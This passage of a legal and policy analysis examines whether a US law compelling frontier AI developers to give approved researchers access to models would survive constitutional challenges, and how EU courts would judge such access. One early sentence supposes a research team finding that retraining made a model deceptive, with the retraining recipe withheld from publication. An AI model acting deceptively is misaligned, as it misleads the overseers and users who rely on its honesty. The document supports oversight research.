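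Congress would also have to decide whether regulators could use what the team found. US statistical law forbids agencies from using a company's answers against it, which encourages honest replies. A similar rule might make developers less hostile to researchers, but it would be hard to defend if the team found that a model was about to cause serious harm. A reasonable compromise would let the clearinghouse warn regulators of imminent danger and otherwise make them wait for the published paper.

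If the clearinghouse approved the project on March 1, 2027, the developer would have until March 15 to object, and the clearinghouse would have to rule by March 29. The team could work from April through June, submit its paper on July 30 and publish it on August 29. If the reviewers removed the retraining recipe, the team could still report that retraining had made the model deceptive, and another approved team could check that finding on the preserved copy.

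## What constitutional limits does compelled access face?

A federal law requiring developers to give approved researchers access to their models would probably survive a constitutional challenge if Congress drafted it carefully. No US court has ruled on such a law, so this prediction is based on cases about hotel registers, pesticide data, farm visits and social media reports. A developer's strongest objections would concern when penalties start, how the law treats secrets the government already holds, and who signs the access order.

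### Searches and the right to object first

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. It can also apply to private parties who search on the government's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal regulations required or encouraged them. Academics who entered a developer's systems under a federal order would probably count as government agents too.

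The clearinghouse would not need evidence of wrongdoing to demand access. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a federal official demanded newspaper companies' records to check whether they were obeying the minimum wage law. The Supreme Court upheld the demands because Congress had authorised the investigation and the records were relevant to it. An access law could meet this test by authorising the clearinghouse to demand access for research into the risks of frontier models. A demand for everything on a developer's servers would still be too broad.

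The developer must also have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 because owners could not get "precompliance review", in which a neutral decisionmaker considers the objection before any penalty applies. Under the ruling, an agency can meet this requirement by issuing a subpoena on a simple form, and a judge or an administrative law judge (an agency official who hears disputes) needs to review it only if the business objects.

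The government might argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, for which looser rules apply. But the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI may be dangerous enough to join them, but it has no comparable history of government oversight.

Under *Patel*, a court might not consider the clearinghouse neutral if it approved a project and then ruled on the developer's objection to it. Daily fines like those in the FRONTIER Act are also a problem, because a developer could owe millions of dollars before it got a ruling. An access law should stop fines from accruing while a judge considers a reasonable objection.

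These cases concern records, but the university team wants to run an experiment. A helpful comparison is Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a lawyer in a federal lawsuit subpoena a company that is not part of the case and make it permit "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling" of electronic material. A developer would answer that a lawsuit has a defined dispute, while researchers follow their curiosity. The approved research plan would therefore have to set limits by stating which model the team may alter, how, and for how long. The total burden would also matter. A developer that had to host ten teams at once would have a much stronger case against compelled access than one that hosted a single team.

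### What *Monsanto* says about promised secrecy

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. Congress later let the EPA disclose much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

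| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency would protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could disclose and use the data on stated terms | No |

Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy between 1972 and 1978 because the statute guaranteed it. After 1978, the company knew the new terms and could decide whether permission to sell a pesticide was worth the loss of secrecy.

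A developer that has already given CAISI confidential information under a cooperative research agreement is in much the same position as Monsanto in the middle period. If Congress now let CAISI pass that information to academics, the developer would have a serious claim. Congress could avoid most such claims by limiting the new sharing power to information that agencies receive after the law takes effect. It could also apply the access duty only to models whose training starts after that date, so that developers would know the terms before they spent the money.

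Advance notice may not be enough if the developer gets nothing in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop received the right to sell the rest in exchange. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison with *Monsanto* because selling raisins is an ordinary activity, not a special benefit like permission to sell a hazardous pesticide. A developer would argue that selling software is also an ordinary activity, while Congress would argue that a model able to attack computer networks is closer to a pesticide. Congress's argument is stronger for a model that has shown such abilities than for one that only exceeds a compute threshold.

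Confidentiality also weakens a takings claim. In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), a hedge fund objected to reporting its investments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that reporting them to the SEC alone was not a taking, because a trade secret keeps its value when the recipient has to protect it. The reporting rules also existed before the fund's holdings passed the $100 million threshold, so the fund could not have expected to avoid them. Developers approaching a compute threshold already in the law would be in a similar position. The comparison is weaker when the recipients are academics, who are more likely than SEC officials to leave for a competitor.

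The nearest AI case is *X.AI v. Bonta*, in which xAI challenged California's AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer with specific evidence of what it would lose might do better. The law firm Jones Walker points to another argument, that AB 2013 covers systems released before developers had any notice of the law. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing.

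A successful claim would usually win compensation but not end the access. In *Monsanto* the Court refused to block the disclosures because the company could sue the federal government for compensation. Compensation depends on what the owner has lost, and if the weights stayed on a secure machine and nobody leaked them, the loss might be little more than staff time and computing costs.

### Researchers on the premises

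Physical entry is riskier for the government than remote access. California once let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the visits were temporary, because the state had removed the owners' right to keep people out. A team that worked eight hours a day in a developer's office for 13 weeks would spend 520 hours there, compared with the 360 hours a year that California allowed organisers on a farm.

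The Court exempted most government health and safety inspections, which it treated as conditions of a licence or another benefit. The condition must be related to the benefit and roughly proportionate to the risk. Examining a model before its release would fit this exemption fairly well, but studying a model out of scientific curiosity when the developer uses it only internally would fit poorly.

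The law could avoid most of this dispute by letting the team work through a secure connection or at the clearinghouse's own site. The developer might then object to handing over a copy of the weights, citing *Horne*, which protects movable property as strictly as land. But because the developer would keep its model, unlike the growers in *Horne*, who lost their raisins, a court would more likely treat the copy as a trade secret and apply *Monsanto*.

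### Opening a model and publishing a report

Under the First Amendment, the government has more freedom to demand information for itself than to make a company publish it. The hedge fund in *Full Value* also argued that the reporting rules compelled it to speak. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the SEC was the only audience for the reports, which it compared to tax returns. The court asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim.

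Confidentiality does not make every demand for information constitutional, however. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that companies had to "opine on" those risks. The law kept the reports confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass because it requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

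An access order requires a developer to do something, not to express an opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made certain federal funds for universities conditional on admitting military recruiters, because the law regulated the universities' conduct rather than their speech. A developer might reply that a model's answers are the developer's own speech and that retraining changes the message. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, though they describe the law on software as unsettled. Even if a model's answers are protected speech, providing an isolated copy that only three researchers can use does not force the developer to express a message.

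Courts scrutinize compelled publication more closely. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state may require the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if it has a good reason and the burden is not excessive. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a California law that made certain pregnancy centres tell clients about state-funded abortions, reasoning that abortion is a controversial topic.

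In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that parts of a California transparency law probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to speak about more than a commercial transaction. Those provisions required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The court suggested that the state could have asked for less, such as whether a company moderated certain categories at all, according to the post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* on Eric Goldman's blog.

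AB 2013 has done better so far. The judge in xAI's case thought the training data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*. *Central Hudson* requires that a law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company had appealed to the Ninth Circuit by June.

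On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a similar dispute over climate reporting. It let California require large companies to publish their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It found that two other requirements probably failed strict scrutiny: reporting emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and predicting how climate change might affect the business. The ruling is preliminary, but it should help a law like AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose facts about their own data.

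By the same reasoning, Congress could probably make developers publish how many research applications they had refused, but it would have more trouble making them publish a forecast of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that a developer publish a summary and redacted copy of its verifier's report is also open to challenge, because the company would have to distribute somebody else's judgement of its safety work. Congress could avoid the problem by having the clearinghouse or the researchers publish the findings, since the developer would then not have to write or distribute them.

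Researchers have speech rights too, and an official who can delete passages before publication imposes a prior restraint, which courts normally distrust. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review. Academics who accepted a short review in exchange for access would be in a similar position, though a court might be less willing to enforce a clause that let officials delete anything a developer found embarrassing.

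### Could a private clearinghouse decide who enters?

Congress could give a private nonprofit most of a clearinghouse's work, but a government agency should make the decision that binds the developer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the larger coal producers and a majority of miners could set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially that the producers' interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated. A clearinghouse whose selection panel included a rival developer's employees would invite the same objection.

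Private bodies may still help an agency if the agency keeps control. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private company to estimate how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for rural, low-income and other users. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the company advises and the FCC decides. The FCC's supervision can be light, since its rules let the estimates take effect if it does nothing for 14 days.

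A private clearinghouse could therefore vet the university team and draft an access order, which the Commerce Department would have 14 days to approve, change or reject. Letting the draft take effect automatically would save time but would be risky, because an access order requires a judgement about whose research is worth exposing a company's secrets, whereas the phone fund involves arithmetic under detailed rules. Requiring an official's signature would be safer.

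Enforcement needs more government involvement. A private authority polices American horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had given the authority too much power to investigate and punish people on its own. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. A clearinghouse could avoid this dispute by leaving subpoenas and penalties to the government.

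### When the statute is vague

An agency cannot count on judges to accept its reading of an unclear access power. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The case involved a federal fisheries agency that could require fishing boats to carry observers. The agency claimed that it could also make herring crews pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, although the statute did not clearly say so.

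If the Commerce Department claimed that its power to inspect "property" under the Defense Production Act included retraining a model, a judge would consider the argument but would not have to defer to it. The judge might also apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher expect that, because of this doctrine, agencies will need new laws from Congress before they can regulate frontier AI. A demand to test one model might be too modest to trigger the doctrine, but a permanent research program covering every leading developer could easily trigger it.

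*Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate choices expressly. A statute could let the commerce secretary decide what technical means of access are "appropriate", and courts would check only whether the secretary had stayed within reasonable limits. Congress should still settle the most disputed points itself, by stating that access covers the weights, internal states and retraining, and by saying who pays for the computers and supervision.

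A list would also help defend the law against a vagueness challenge. xAI argued that nobody could tell what AB 2013 meant by a "high-level summary". The judge was unconvinced because the statute follows the phrase with twelve specific topics.

### How European courts would test an access right

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property, including intellectual property, in Article 17. Article 52 allows a law to limit these rights if it leaves their essence intact and is proportionate. A court asks whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the company is excessive.

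*Sky Österreich* (2013) is an encouraging precedent for researchers. An EU directive let broadcasters show short news extracts from events to which a competitor held exclusive rights. Sky, which had bought the Austrian rights to Europa League football, could charge them only the cost of providing access. The Court of Justice upheld the rule because the public's access to information justified the limit on Sky's business. It also rejected Sky's property claim because the company had bought its rights after the directive took effect, reasoning similar to that in *Monsanto*.

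A developer would point out that 90 seconds of football footage reveals much less than a model's weights. The EU could respond by requiring secure computers, limiting the research period and penalizing leaks. It would also need evidence that developers' voluntary programs were inadequate, because a working voluntary scheme would be a less restrictive alternative.

EU law is less strict than *Patel* about when a judge must review an inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted competition inspections without a judge's prior approval because companies could challenge them afterwards. But it annulled two later inspections because, before the first inspection, the Commission had told its staff about a suspicion outside that inspection's stated scope. A research team that went beyond its approved question and examined a developer's unrelated secrets could create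 a similar legal problem.

### What to write into the statute

| A developer's objection | Drafting that answers it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable search | A judge hears objections before fines start; each order defines the experiment; the law caps simultaneous projects | Whether a long experiment counts as an inspection |
| Taking of secrets | The duties cover models and information that come after the law; the government pays reasonable costs | Claims over models already in training |
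| Taking by entry | The team works remotely or at the clearinghouse | Disputes over studies that need the developer's own site |
| Compelled speech | Researchers publish the findings; developers publish only facts about themselves | A change in Supreme Court doctrine |
| Private power | A federal official signs every access order | Claims that the official approves everything |
| Unclear authority | The text names weights, internal states and retraining | New techniques that the text did not foresee |

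Congress should also say that the access duty survives if a court strikes down a publication duty. In both *X Corp.* and the climate case, the Ninth Circuit told the lower court to decide whether the valid parts of the law could stand alone. Morrison Foerster warns that California could lose its entire emissions reporting law if the valid parts cannot stand alone.

Careful drafting cannot protect the first researchers from a lawsuit. xAI waited 65 days for a ruling on its request to block AB 2013, from December 29, 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *XAI v Bonta*) to March 4, 2026. X Corp. waited almost a year, including its appeal. A judge would have good reason to pause an access order in the meantime, because researchers cannot forget a trade secret if the developer later wins. The law could set short deadlines for objections and appeals, but a judge facing new constitutional questions might still need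 longer than the three months planned for the university team's project.
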